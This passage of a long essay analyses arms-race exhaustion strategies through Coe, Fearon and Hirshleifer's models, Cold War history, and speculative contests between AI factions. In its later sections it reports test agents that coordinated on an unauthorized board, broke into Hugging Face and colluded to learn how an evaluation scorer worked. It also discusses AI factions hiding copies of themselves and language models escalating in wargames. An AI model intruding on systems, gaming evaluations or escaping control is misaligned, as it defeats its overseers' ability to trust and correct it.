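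Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls this situation "costly peace". In his account, war becomes unavoidable when peace would leave the two sides with less in total than fighting would. Suppose the initiator produces 100 units a year and the target 50. War would permanently reduce their combined output from 150 to 120, and the winner would take all of it and no longer need to arm. If the target has a one-in-three chance of winning, war is worth an average of 40 units a year to the target and 80 to the initiator.

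| Units left each year | Initiator | Target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, moderate arming (10 and 15) | 90 | 35 | 125 |
| Peace, heavy arming (15 and 25) | 85 | 25 | 110 |
| War, on average | 80 | 40 | 120 |

Under moderate arming the target would prefer war, which gives it 40 units a year, to peace, which gives it 35. But the initiator can prevent war by giving up 5 to 10 units a year, in money or disputed territory, and still be better off than if they fought. Under heavy arming no concession is enough, because the target needs at least 40 units and the initiator at least 80, and peace leaves only 110 to share. Raising the target's burden from 30 to 50 percent therefore leaves the initiator unable to buy peace, and the target will fight.

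The example also assumes that the two sides cannot agree to arm less, since such an agreement could restore peace. Coe accepts this, and attributes the costs of peace to the same inability to trust or verify promises that prevents arms control.

In Fearon's model, arms last, so two equal states can build until neither would gain from a surprise attack and then stop. How much they must build depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. With Fearon's illustrative values, if a state with four units beats a state with three 57 percent of the time, both build three units and stop. If the same lead wins 64 percent of the time, they would need six units each, and they prefer to fight at the start, at even odds. If they already had four units each, they would build the rest, because less of the cost would remain. This agrees with the view, which Ekman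 took from Huntington, that an arms race is most dangerous at the beginning.

Fearon (2018) adds a feedback loop in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*. When a state arms to deter a rival, the expense makes peace less attractive to that state. The rival then has more reason to fear an attack, so it also arms more, which makes peace less attractive to both.

The table also leaves out some benefits of peace, such as trade. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, weigh the savings from ending an arms competition by war against the destruction and the loss of trade. If trade added 15 units to the heavily armed peace, the total would be 125, and concessions could again prevent the war. The United States traded little with the Soviet Union but trades a great deal with China. Fearon also found that when only one state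 wants conquest, war is quite unlikely for almost any reasonable numbers, because the peaceful state usually arms and the aggressive one then gives up.

Japan in 1941 is the most obvious case of a country that attacked because it expected its rival to outbuild it. Congress had voted in 1940 to expand the US Navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet, about 70 percent as large as the American one in 1941, would be down to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. An American oil embargo gave them a shorter deadline and probably mattered more to the timing. The naval expansion affected Japanese calculations as an attempt to exhaust Japan would have, though that was not its purpose. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, count Japan and Germany in the Second World War among the weak but rising states that went to war, which is hard to explain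 with theories that expect rising states to wait.

Coe's own example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, in which the stronger side attacked. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States contained Iraq with sanctions, air patrols and troops stationed nearby. One study that Coe uses put the future cost of containment at $300 billion to $700 billion and the cost of a war at $100 billion to $870 billion. Another put the cost of a war at $100 billion to $2 trillion. Coe argues that containment was becoming more expensive, that war seemed to be getting cheaper, and that officials came to believe war would cost less than containment.

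The ranges overlap so much that they could have justified either choice, and Coe agrees that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were necessary to win public support. His account is better at explaining why some officials wanted the war before 2001 than at showing that cost decided the matter. It is still a warning for initiators, because the stronger side can grow so tired of keeping pressure on a weaker rival that it starts the war itself.

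### The war scare of 1983

Nuclear weapons weaken the case for attacking to save money. If a war would leave only 10 of the 150 units in the example, arming would have to consume more than 140 before war became worthwhile. A nuclear power might instead strike first because it believes its enemy is about to. Some evidence suggests that American pressure brought Soviet leaders closer to that belief in the early 1980s.

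In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. According to a secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB also had a computer model that expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. The KGB reportedly regarded 60 percent as safe and 40 percent as critical, and by 1984 the figure had dropped to 45. If the report is accurate, the people looking for an attack treated losing ground in the competition as a warning sign in itself.

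In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

Others doubt that the danger was so great. American intelligence agencies judged in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent and that much of their talk of war was propaganda against the new American missiles in Europe. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, using Eastern European and Soviet records, that Soviet intelligence recognized Able Archer as an exercise. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, did the most to alert the West to RYaN, but he also said that his colleagues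 did not believe the threat was real and sent Moscow the alarming reports it wanted.

Soviet leaders probably feared an American attack in a general way, but there is little good evidence that they came close to launching their own during NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983. Their fear also doesn't show that military spending was pushing them towards war. The Pershing II missiles about to arrive in West Germany could reach Soviet targets in minutes, which was frightening whatever they cost. But an initiator that wants its rival to feel outmatched cannot easily control what the rival concludes. Reagan seems to have recognized this. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended it.

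### Knowing when to stop

Reassurance of that kind is hard to give if the initiator has never said what would satisfy it. Reagan's directives set no date or Soviet action at which the military pressure would end, and the planning method that Marshall inspired always provided for a next move.

A strategy without an end point can continue after the target has adapted, and this may not be visible in the total spending. Suppose the initiator spends 1 unit a year for ten years. The target spends 3 units a year in response for the first five years, then finds a cheaper answer and spends 0.2 a year. Over the decade the initiator spends 10 units and the target 16, a respectable cost-exchange ratio of 1.6. In the last five years, however, the ratio is only 0.2, and the initiator is straining itself more than its rival even if the rival's economy is half the size of its own. The initiator should have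 stopped in the sixth year, but by then its own contractors and armed services would have had reasons to keep the programme.

The containment of Iraq relied on sanctions more than on arms, but it shows how pressure can outlast its purpose. According to Coe, Washington expected Iraqi generals to remove Saddam Hussein soon after the Gulf War, and adopted containment while it waited. He survived repeated plots, and by 1999 American officials thought further attempts were unlikely to succeed. Iraq had meanwhile suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, hoping to have the sanctions lifted, but they continued for seven more years. Washington could not confirm the change. Saddam would not let inspectors look everywhere because he feared they would help his enemies kill him. He also planned to restart the programmes once the sanctions ended, so American suspicion was reasonable. But since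 American policy was also to remove him, he could not expect full compliance to end the pressure.

Schelling had argued decades earlier that threats work only if the other side believes that giving in will stop the punishment. The initiator of a cost-imposing strategy must so name something the target can do, such as withdrawing a type of missile, and be able to check that the target has done it. Inspection therefore remains a problem even if the initiator sincerely wants to stop.

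A credible end point also makes an attack less attractive. In the heavily armed peace above, the target is left with 25 units a year, against an average of 40 if it fights. Suppose it looks fifty years ahead and expects to keep all 50 units of its annual output once the competition ends. Fighting now is then worth 2,000 units. Even if the initiator offers no concessions, enduring the pressure is worth more than fighting if the pressure ends in less than twenty years, and worth less if it lasts longer. The initiator may not want to announce a date, since a target that knows when the pressure will end can simply wait, but a target that expects it never to end has much less reason to wait.

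## When pressure leads to total mobilization: a model

How long a target will endure pressure depends on how heavy its military burden becomes. In 1988, Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a model for calculating the burdens of two rivals when each chooses its best reply to the other. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) give a simple version in *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field. They credit the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo with a similar model in 1954, which had almost no influence on other economists.

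### Two rivals and one pool

Two sides have resources *R*₁ and *R*₂, which here means whatever each has left after bare upkeep. Each side divides its resources between arms, *G*, and production. One unit of resources makes one unit of either, so together the two sides produce

*Y* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ − *G*₁ − *G*₂

All of this output goes into a common pool, and the winner of the contest takes the whole pool. Side 1's chance of winning depends on its arms relative to side 2's:

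*p*₁ = *G*₁ᵐ ÷ (*G*₁ᵐ + *G*₂ᵐ)

The exponent *m* measures how decisive the contest is. A side with twice its rival's arms wins two times in three when *m* is 1 and eight times in nine when *m* is 3. In some older equations of combat the larger force always wins, and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, treats these as the limiting case in which *m* is infinite.

Each side keeps buying arms until one more unit costs as much as it gains. An extra unit raises side 1's chance of winning by *m* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ ÷ *G*₁, and the prize is the pool, *Y*. The unit also takes one unit of output out of the pool, but side 1 loses that output only if it would have won, which happens with probability *p*₁. Side 1 therefore stops when

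*m* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *Y* ÷ *G*₁ = *p*₁

which simplifies to *G*₁ = *m* × *p*₂ × *Y*. By the same reasoning, *G*₂ = *m* × *p*₁ × *Y*. Dividing one equation by the other gives *G*₁ ÷ *G*₂ = *p*₂ ÷ *p*₁. If side 1 had more arms, the left side would be above 1, but side 1 would also be likelier to win, so the right side would be below 1. The equation can hold only if both sides buy the same quantity of arms, *g*, and have an even chance of winning. Then *g* = *m* × *Y* ÷ 2, and since *Y* is *R*₁ + *R*₂ − 2*g*,

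*g* = *m* × (*R*₁ + *R*₂) ÷ (2 × (1 + *m*))

Two equal sides each spend *m* ÷ (1 + *m*) of their resources on arms, which is half when *m* is 1 and three-quarters when *m* is 3.

When the sides have unequal resources, the poorer one still buys as many arms as the richer one for as long as it can afford them, because it has just as much to win and less output of its own to give up. Suppose *R*₁ is 2 and *R*₂ is 1. If *m* is 1, each side buys 0.75 units of arms, which is 37.5 percent of the richer side's resources and 75 percent of the poorer side's. If *m* is 2, each buys 1 unit, and the poorer side has nothing left for production.

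The poorer side reaches total mobilization when *g* equals everything it has. Setting *g* equal to *R*₂ and rearranging gives the resource ratio at which this happens:

*R*₁ ÷ *R*₂ = (2 + *m*) ÷ *m*

| Decisiveness, *m* | Burden of two equal sides | Burdens when resources are 2 and 1 | Resource ratio at which the poorer side is fully mobilized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 25% and 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% and 75% | 3 |
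| 2 | 67% | 50% and 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 56% and 100% | 1.67 |

If both sides bore equal burdens in money terms, the richer side would have no advantage, and that is nearly what happens in this model. With resources of 2 and 1 and an *m* of 1, the pool is 1.5 units and each side can expect half of it, or 0.75. If neither had armed and each had kept its own output, the richer side would have had 2 units and the poorer side 1, so the contest leaves them worse off by 1.25 and 0.25 units respectively. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) named this tendency, explained that poorer contenders have good reason to fight harder, and found that the richer side gains ground only when the contest is decisive enough.

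### What an initiator can do about it

An initiator might hope to push its target towards total mobilization by buying more arms than *g*. In Hirshleifer's model this fails. When *m* is 1, the target's best reply to any quantity of initiator's arms works out as

*G*₂ = √(*G*₁ × (*R*₁ + *R*₂)) − *G*₁

With resources of 2 for the initiator and 1 for the target, the replies are as follows.

| Initiator's arms | Initiator's burden | Target's best reply | Target's burden |
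|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.72 | 72% |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 0.73 | 73% |
| 1.50 | 75% | 0.62 | 62% |

The target's burden barely changes as the initiator doubles its spending from 0.5 to 1 unit, and it falls if the initiator spends more than that. More arms for the initiator give the target more reason to catch up, but they also shrink the pool, so the target has less to win by catching up. The two effects cancel exactly when both sides spend *g*, whatever the value of *m*. If the initiator goes slightly above *g*, the cost-exchange ratio on the extra money is zero.

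The target's burden does rise with decisiveness, *m*. An initiator could raise *m* by fielding weapons that turn a modest lead into a victory, such as missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. Between equal rivals, though, raising *m* from 1 to 2 increases each side's burden from 50 to 67 percent, which brings neither closer to exhausting the other.

If the initiator has twice the target's resources, the same change raises the target's burden from 75 to 100 percent and the initiator's from 37.5 to 50 percent. Each side's expected share of the pool falls from 0.75 units to 0.5. Raising *m* further to 3 helps the initiator a little, because the target has run out of resources and can no longer match it. The initiator then wins 58 percent of the time and can expect 0.51 units, against 0.37 for the target. This is still much less than the 0.75 it could expect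 when *m* was 1, so an initiator would choose it only if it cared more about finishing ahead than about how much it ended up with.

The target can also lower *m*, for example by putting its missiles on submarines. Accurate missiles do not help an attacker who cannot find the submarines, so a lead in missiles counts for less.

A stronger civilian economy has a drawback for the initiator. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model a contest in which one side is better at turning resources into ordinary goods but no better at turning them into arms. Suppose both sides have 1 unit of resources, *m* is 1, and the initiator gets four times as much output as the target from each unit it puts into production. The initiator then gives up four times as many goods for each weapon. It spends 42 percent of its resources on arms and the target spends 83 percent, so the target looks close to exhaustion, but the target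 has twice as many arms and wins two times in three.

If the initiator is also four times better at making weapons, the result reverses. This puts it in the same position as a side with four times the resources, which is above the ratio of 3 in the table, and the target must put everything into arms. The initiator spends about 31 percent but wins only 55 percent of the time, because the target's total mobilization keeps the contest close. Marshal Ogarkov's private remark about the quality of American weapons suggests that this second case better describes the Cold War, though nobody would put the American lead at four to one in every type of weapon.

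### When less than everything is at stake

In Hirshleifer's model, two sides fight over everything that either produces. A war of survival comes close to this, and a contest between AI factions for the same hardware might too, but most rivals expect to keep most of what they make even if things go badly.

Suppose each side keeps part of its own output whatever happens, and only the share *s* goes into the pool. Working through the same steps gives

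*g* = *s* × *m* × (*R*₁ + *R*₂) ÷ (2 × (2 − *s* + *s* × *m*))

When *s* is 1, this is Hirshleifer's result. When *m* is 1 and the sides are equal, each side's burden is half of *s*, so a contest over a tenth of output leads each to spend 5 percent. If the sides have resources of 2 and 1 and a fifth of output is at stake, the richer side's burden is 7.5 percent and the poorer side's is 15 percent.

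Trade between the rivals also lowers the ceiling on mobilization. Hirshleifer's 1991 paper allows for economies that need each other's products, and *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) restates its equations. Each side's output is then worth more alongside the other's, so the pool is no longer a simple sum, and the last units of a nearly idle economy become very valuable to both sides. If the pool is the square of the sum of the two outputs' square roots, resources of 2 and 1 and an *m* of 2 lead to burdens of about 52 and 80 percent, compared with 50 and 100 in the simple version. The target never reaches total mobilization under this rule, because the value of an extra unit of its production rises without limit as its production nears zero. This would matter more between the United States and China than it did in the Cold War.

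### When the rivals can make a deal

In the model, neither side can commit to disarming. If both were unarmed, either could take the whole pool by buying a tiny amount of arms, so an unarmed peace would collapse immediately.

An agreement to arm less is easier to sustain than that suggests. Resources are again 2 and 1, and *m* is 1. If both sides agree to halve their arms from 0.75 to 0.375, the odds stay even and the pool grows from 1.5 to 2.25, so each side can expect 1.125 units. A side that cheats does best by building 0.69 units of arms. It can then expect 1.25 units, a one-time gain of 0.13, while the other side can expect 0.69. If the other side notices and goes back to 0.75 the next year, the cheat gets 0.375 units less each year than it would have under the agreement. Even a government that valued next year's output at a third of this year's would keep the agreement.

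That calculation assumes that each side can see within a year what the other has built, which may require inspections. It also assumes that the contest repeats every year, which would not be true if one side could win outright by cheating once.

Dividing the prize peacefully doesn't remove the need for arms either. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that spending on arms is the same if *p*₁ is read as side 1's share in a negotiated division, with arms as bargaining power. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2023) extend this to many periods. In their model, rivals who settle must keep arming because they renegotiate each period under the threat of war.

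### When some level of arms is enough

The formula for *p*₁ depends on the ratio of the two sides' arms, so a side can always gain by adding more. A side with no arms loses everything to a rival with one rifle. Hirshleifer thought this formula suited an open battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. For contests with sanctuaries and imperfect information, he proposed a formula in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two forces. With the parameter value he uses in his examples, a lead of 10 units gives about a 60 percent chance of winning, whether the forces are 10 and 0 or 1,010 and 1,000.

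Under the gap formula, both sides may choose to buy nothing. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, they compete for a fixed prize of 100, and the first unit of arms raises a side's expected winnings by only the 1 unit it costs. Neither side has a reason to start, and each expects 50. In another example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 and wins 93 percent of the time. The other spends nothing, because it can expect 7 units without arming, more than it would get by keeping up. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyses the same kind of contest in full and sorts the outcomes into peace, submission, insurgency and war. A strategy of exhaustion would fail against a rival that submits, because the rival would not spend anything on arms.

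In Fearon's model, an attacker needs a fixed multiple, *f*, of the defender's arms to win, and two equal states stop building at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1 ÷ (*f* − 1). Each side builds 1 unit if *f* is 3, 3 units if it is 1.5, and 11 units if it is 1.1. Fearon finds a permanent race only in the limit where *f* is 1 and the defender has no advantage. Hirshleifer's climb towards total mobilization requires conditions close to that limit, where no quantity of arms makes a side safe.

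### Arming now or growing first

Hirshleifer's model covers a single period, so it leaves out investment. Over ten or twenty years, a country can also put resources into factories and buy more arms later.

Whether it is wise to invest while a rival arms depends on how safe the investing side is in the meantime. Suppose each side has 10 units, and every unit invested becomes 2 units after a decade. One side puts all 10 into arms, and the other invests all 10. If the armed side attacks at once, it wins everything. But suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's forces. The investing side can then buy 3.4 units of arms, enough to deter an attack by 10, and invest the other 6.6. After a decade it has 13.2 new units to spend, while its rival has 10 units of ageing weapons and no new resources. If an attacker needs only 1.5 times the defender's forces, the investing side must hold 6.7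 units of arms and has only 6.6 new units after a decade.

An initiator that arms early to exhaust its target therefore risks harming itself more than its target. China's leaders chose growth in the 1980s. Deng Xiaoping cut the army by a million men and told his generals to wait until the economy could afford modern equipment. China could do this partly because a small nuclear force was enough to deter an attack.

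The incentive to grow is weaker when everything is at stake. In Hirshleifer's model, each side can expect (*R*₁ + *R*₂) ÷ (2 × (1 + *m*)) units. When *m* is 1, a side that adds 1 unit to its resources gains only a quarter of a unit, its rival gains the same, and the remaining half-unit goes into arms. When *m* is 3, each side gains an eighth of a unit. Garfinkel and Skaperdas expect such losses to grow over time, because insecure rivals will put too much into weapons and too little into innovation.

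The poorer side's advantage may also fade. *Continuing Conflict* models two groups fighting over a renewable resource for many periods, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at one. It finds that Hirshleifer's paradox of power corrects itself. A poor country may benefit from matching a rich one's arms for a year, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that it could keep this up for forty years.

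### The burdens of the Cold War

If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one and everything was at stake, the model with an *m* of 1 predicts burdens of 75 percent for the Soviet Union and 37.5 percent for the United States. The American burden peaked at 6.3 percent under Reagan, and estimates of the Soviet burden run from about 12 to 25 percent, so the model's predictions are too high by a factor of about five.

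Allowing for upkeep widens the gap. The two populations were about the same size, so suppose that upkeep took 30 units from each country, out of an American output of 100 and a Soviet output of 50. That leaves 70 and 20 units, a ratio of 3.5, which is above the threshold of 3. In the model, the Soviet Union therefore puts all 20 units, or 40 percent of its output, into arms. It actually spent 15 percent, or 7.5 units.

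The model is more accurate in comparing the two sides. It implies that a country with half the output will carry about twice the burden, and the Soviet burden was two or three times the American one. The two countries spent roughly similar amounts on their forces. The model's accuracy here may be partly luck, since it assumes that each side calculates its best reply, and Marshall's work gave reasons to doubt that Soviet planners did.

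Either of two changes brings the model's burdens down to roughly the real levels. If everything was at stake but *m* was only 0.1, the burdens would be 6.8 percent for the United States and 13.6 percent for the Soviet Union. If *m* was 1 but only a fifth of output was at stake, they would be 7.5 and 15 percent. Both explanations fit the spending figures equally well, so the figures cannot show which is closer to the truth.

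In the Second World War, when the Soviet Union was fighting for its existence and more arms plainly improved its chances, it put about 60 percent of its output into the war. The United States, much richer and further from the fighting, reached about 40 percent. So governments will go most of the way to total mobilization when the model's assumptions are close to true. After 1945 the Soviet Union still faced a hostile rival with a stronger economy, but by the 1960s both countries had enough nuclear weapons that no lead by the other could make conquest worthwhile.

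Arms control is a less likely explanation. The American military burden fell from about 14 percent in 1953, at the end of the Korean War, to less than 8 percent in 1965, seven years before the two governments agreed to any important limits on their nuclear forces. More weapons would have added little to either rival's safety and given it no prospect of seizing what the other produced, so both could use most of their output for other things.

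The model failed mainly in assuming that no level of arms is ever enough. Soviet spending stayed well above what nuclear deterrence alone required, because Moscow also kept very large armies in Europe and on the Chinese border, and because its arms makers were hard to refuse. An American weapon could raise that spending slightly, but to bring about total mobilization, American planners would have had to convince Soviet leaders that their nuclear forces might soon fail to protect them. Some of SDI's admirers believed it could do that, but leaders convinced of this would also have had a very strong reason to strike first.

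## Could rival AI factions exhaust one another?

Hirshleifer's model overstated the burdens of the Cold War mainly because neither superpower could hope to conquer the other. The model might better fit some contests between AI systems. Two AI factions with conflicting goals might each run their own mines, power stations, chip factories and robots, with no human able to overrule either. Each would have to decide how much of its output to put into weapons, and either might try to make the other put in too much.

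No rival AI factions exist. Companies and governments own the computers that AI systems run on, and they pay for the electricity. The closest case so far to a group of AI systems acting without permission came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorized. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack.

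SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how an automated scorer marked their answers to a security test. They were cooperating on OpenAI's computers to do well on that test. They had no resources of their own to protect and no rival group to arm against.

AI systems might come to control resources legally. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses letting AI agents act through corporations, and accepts that successful ones would accumulate wealth. A human owner would not normally let an AI spend the company's assets on the AI's own goals. But if the company did well, the owner might reasonably give the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets as it liked.

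The other obvious route is for governments to hand factories and weapons to AI systems to keep up with one another. Governments are already competing over military AI, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, as arguing that this competition does not meet the standard definition of an arms race. Spending on military AI is growing far more slowly than it did in real arms races, and AI is a general-purpose technology that cannot be counted the way battleships can.

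### Arms against growth

A government that spends more of its country's output on the military takes goods from people who can protest, vote or stop working. It also has to feed them, which limited even the Soviet effort in the Second World War. An AI faction might have no population to feed or keep content. Its upkeep would then be electricity and replacements for worn-out machines. If those took 20 of the 100 units it produced each year, it could put the other 80 into weapons.

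It could also put the 80 units into growth, which might be much faster than any country's today. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly an economy could grow without new technology if machines did all the work, including building more machines. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, used 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated that output could double roughly every year, or every 20 months if only half of it went back into growth.

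These figures assume AI that can do any human job, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. He also expects the first doubling of today's economy to take several years, because robots and the machine tools that make them would be scarce at first. A forum post, *The industrial explosion*, gives a similar figure of about a year for robot factories to copy themselves.

Suppose factions A and B each start with an output of 100 units a year. A reinvests everything, and its output doubles every year. B puts half its output into weapons, and its output doubles every 20 months. After five years A produces 3,200 units a year and B produces 800. By then B has put about 840 units into weapons, which A could match in about three months if it stopped investing and made only weapons.

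Meanwhile, A would need enough arms to deter a surprise attack. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, these arms would take about a seventh of A's output in the first year and a smaller share later, but they would take far more if a slight advantage is enough.

A third faction that stayed out of an arms race would benefit most. If factions A and B both put half their output into arms for five years while faction C reinvested everything, C would end up with four times the output of either. Binder expects competition to push countries and companies to reinvest most of what they produce. This would discourage an arms race, because a faction worried about falling behind has a reason to build factories first.

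Fast growth also changes how induced spending affects the target. A country that loses factories has too many workers for its remaining machines, so each new machine adds a lot of output and the country partly catches up. An automated economy builds its workers along with everything else, so it doesn't catch up this way. If an induced arms programme leaves it with a fifth less productive capacity and it keeps growing at the same rate, it will stay a fifth smaller than it would have been. If output doubles every year, that puts it about four months behind.

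The initiator's own spending delays it in the same way. If it gives up 5 percent of its capacity to make a rival of equal size give up 20 percent, it falls back by a little under a month and the rival by about four. The initiator therefore gains a lead of about three months from a cost-exchange ratio of 4, which would be excellent by Cold War standards.

### How long a lead would have to be

In Hirshleifer's model, the poorer side puts everything into arms once its rival is rich enough, with the threshold depending on decisiveness, *m*. If output doubles at a steady rate, the required resource advantage can be expressed as a head start.

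| Decisiveness, *m* | Resource ratio at which the poorer side is fully mobilized | Head start if output doubles every year | Head start if output doubles every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 28 months | 46 months |
| 1 | 3 | 19 months | 32 months |
| 2 | 2 | 12 months | 20 months |
| 3 | 1.67 | 9 months | 15 months |

Binder points out that a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's production, which is past the threshold when *m* is 1. The leader could pass it just by starting earlier or growing faster, without a cost-imposing strategy. Gaining three months by provoking its rival would add little.

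The follower's total mobilization would not last long either. When the leader has four times the follower's resources and *m* is 1, the leader spends about 31 percent of its resources on arms and can invest the rest, while the follower invests nothing. If each unit the leader invests adds a unit of yearly resources, its advantage grows from four times the follower's resources to nearly seven times within a year. The follower's chance of winning is highest at the start, so heavy pressure is more likely to lead to an early attack than to a long decline.

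*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this danger between states. One state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage over a rival. The rival cannot tell whether the leader would use that advantage to end its independence, and may attack before the leader can do so. The leader can try to reassure the rival by restricting its own future actions, or by making a sacrifice that only a restrained state would accept. An initiator trying to exhaust a rival has to do nearly the opposite and keep the rival afraid, or the rival will stop spending.

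Faster growth would leave factions even less time to exhaust one another. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a case for output doubling weekly, and whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. At that rate, a two-week head start would give a fourfold advantage.

All this assumes that a lead in resources makes victory more likely, but factions might find ways to protect themselves with few resources, as the nuclear powers did. An AI faction could hide copies of itself. If each of a hundred copies independently had a 5 percent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one survived would be over 99 percent. But a surviving copy cannot run without computers and electricity, and hiding copies does not protect the faction's factories.

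The ability to retaliate would better protect poorer factions. Chip factories and large power stations are fragile and slow to replace, so a few surviving missiles might do enough damage to deter a much richer faction. The poorer faction could then ignore most of its rival's purchases. The main threat to this deterrent is a breakthrough in hacking. A faction that could take over its rival's machines might disable the missiles and capture the factories intact, which would make a small lead more decisive and victory more valuable. Nobody knows which situation is more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* finds that current evidence from human wars may favour defence.

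### Do language models arm?

Researchers can observe AI systems making choices like these mostly in experiments where language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, play the leaders of invented countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment, in which eight countries, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. The researchers tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0, and ran each one ten times from each of three starting situations.

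On each turn a country chose from 27 actions, including one that raised its military capacity by 1 and another that lowered it by 1 through disarmament. Military capacity rose steadily with every model and in every situation, including one in which nothing had happened to start a conflict. This happened even though disarmament was always available and improved other measures, such as political stability. In rare cases the competition ended with a country using nuclear weapons. The researchers speculated that the models equated military spending with security.

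The same five models had already behaved quite differently in another game. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) adapts Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers fight over territory. Each year, players earn one point for every territory they control that can support an army, minus one for every army or fleet they keep. They try to maximize their own points, and nobody wins by having more than the others.

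The researchers proved for a simplified board that players can all disarm early and keep the peace by threatening to seize the territory of anyone who rearms. In the full game, most of the models did well by disarming together, but this left them vulnerable to players designed to exploit them.

The rules probably account for much of the difference. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, players can see that each army loses them a point a year. Rivera and colleagues gave their countries histories and ambitions that sometimes conflicted, and measured the size of each country's forces, not its military burden. Their result shows that some models choose to arm when that seems to be what a national leader would do, but not how much they would sacrifice to do it.

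Neither experiment tests deliberate exhaustion, nor do the more recent ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies Rivera's design to more realistic conflicts and focuses on legal risk and harm to civilians. *CivBench* (2026) uses Civilization VI, a long strategy game in which players develop an economy as well as an army, but it pits one language model against the game's built-in opponents.

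Researchers could fairly easily turn *Welfare Diplomacy* into such a test. Under the present rules a player gains nothing from a neighbour's waste, so they would have to reward one player for its rival's losses as well as its own gains. That player might then keep one army on the border, giving up 1 point a year, to induce its neighbour to keep three. The models in these games write down their reasoning before they move, which would give researchers better evidence of whether the player expected this response than historians usually have about a defence ministry.

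Even a clear result would have limited value. Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn that details of the instructions probably affected the models' behaviour. A language model trained on thousands of accounts of the Cold War may copy the strategists in them. It has no factories to lose, and its choices in a ten-minute game may be a poor guide to those of a system that has spent years building up an economy.

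### Predicting a rival machine

Marshall predicted Soviet behaviour from the habits of large organizations. AI systems have habits too, and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how well they can predict one another. Payne, a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each model forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

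Claude's forecasts were wrong by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models correctly described GPT-5.2 as usually doing less than it threatened, and Claude as doing more than it announced once the stakes were high. But their forecasts could fail badly in the 12 games with a deadline. GPT-5.2's typical peak escalation rose from 175 in games without a deadline to 900 in games with one. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a full nuclear attack and won.

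Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. The change is still a warning for an initiator, because a strategy of exhaustion is supposed to make the target feel that it is running out of time. Habits that the initiator observed while the target felt safe might disappear as the strategy began to work.

Language models also answer the same question inconsistently. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and asked each question five times. On escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and something milder in others.

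An initiator can plan around this kind of randomness because it needs only the odds of each response. In the invented bomber example, better knowledge of the odds turned a losing exchange into a winning one. A faction that had stolen a copy of its rival could ask the copy the same question a thousand times and count how often it gave each answer, which Marshall could never do with the Soviet General Staff. The rival could respond by changing its model often or having a different system make its decisions.

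Predicting a target's response well would be less useful if the target always found the cheapest adequate reply. A faction that can test thousands of designs in simulation would probably miss fewer cheap countermeasures than a ministry does. An initiator also couldn't easily tie up the faction's best engineers, because the faction could copy them as long as it had processors to run the copies. Processors would be the scarce resource, and any used to design radars would be unavailable for other work.

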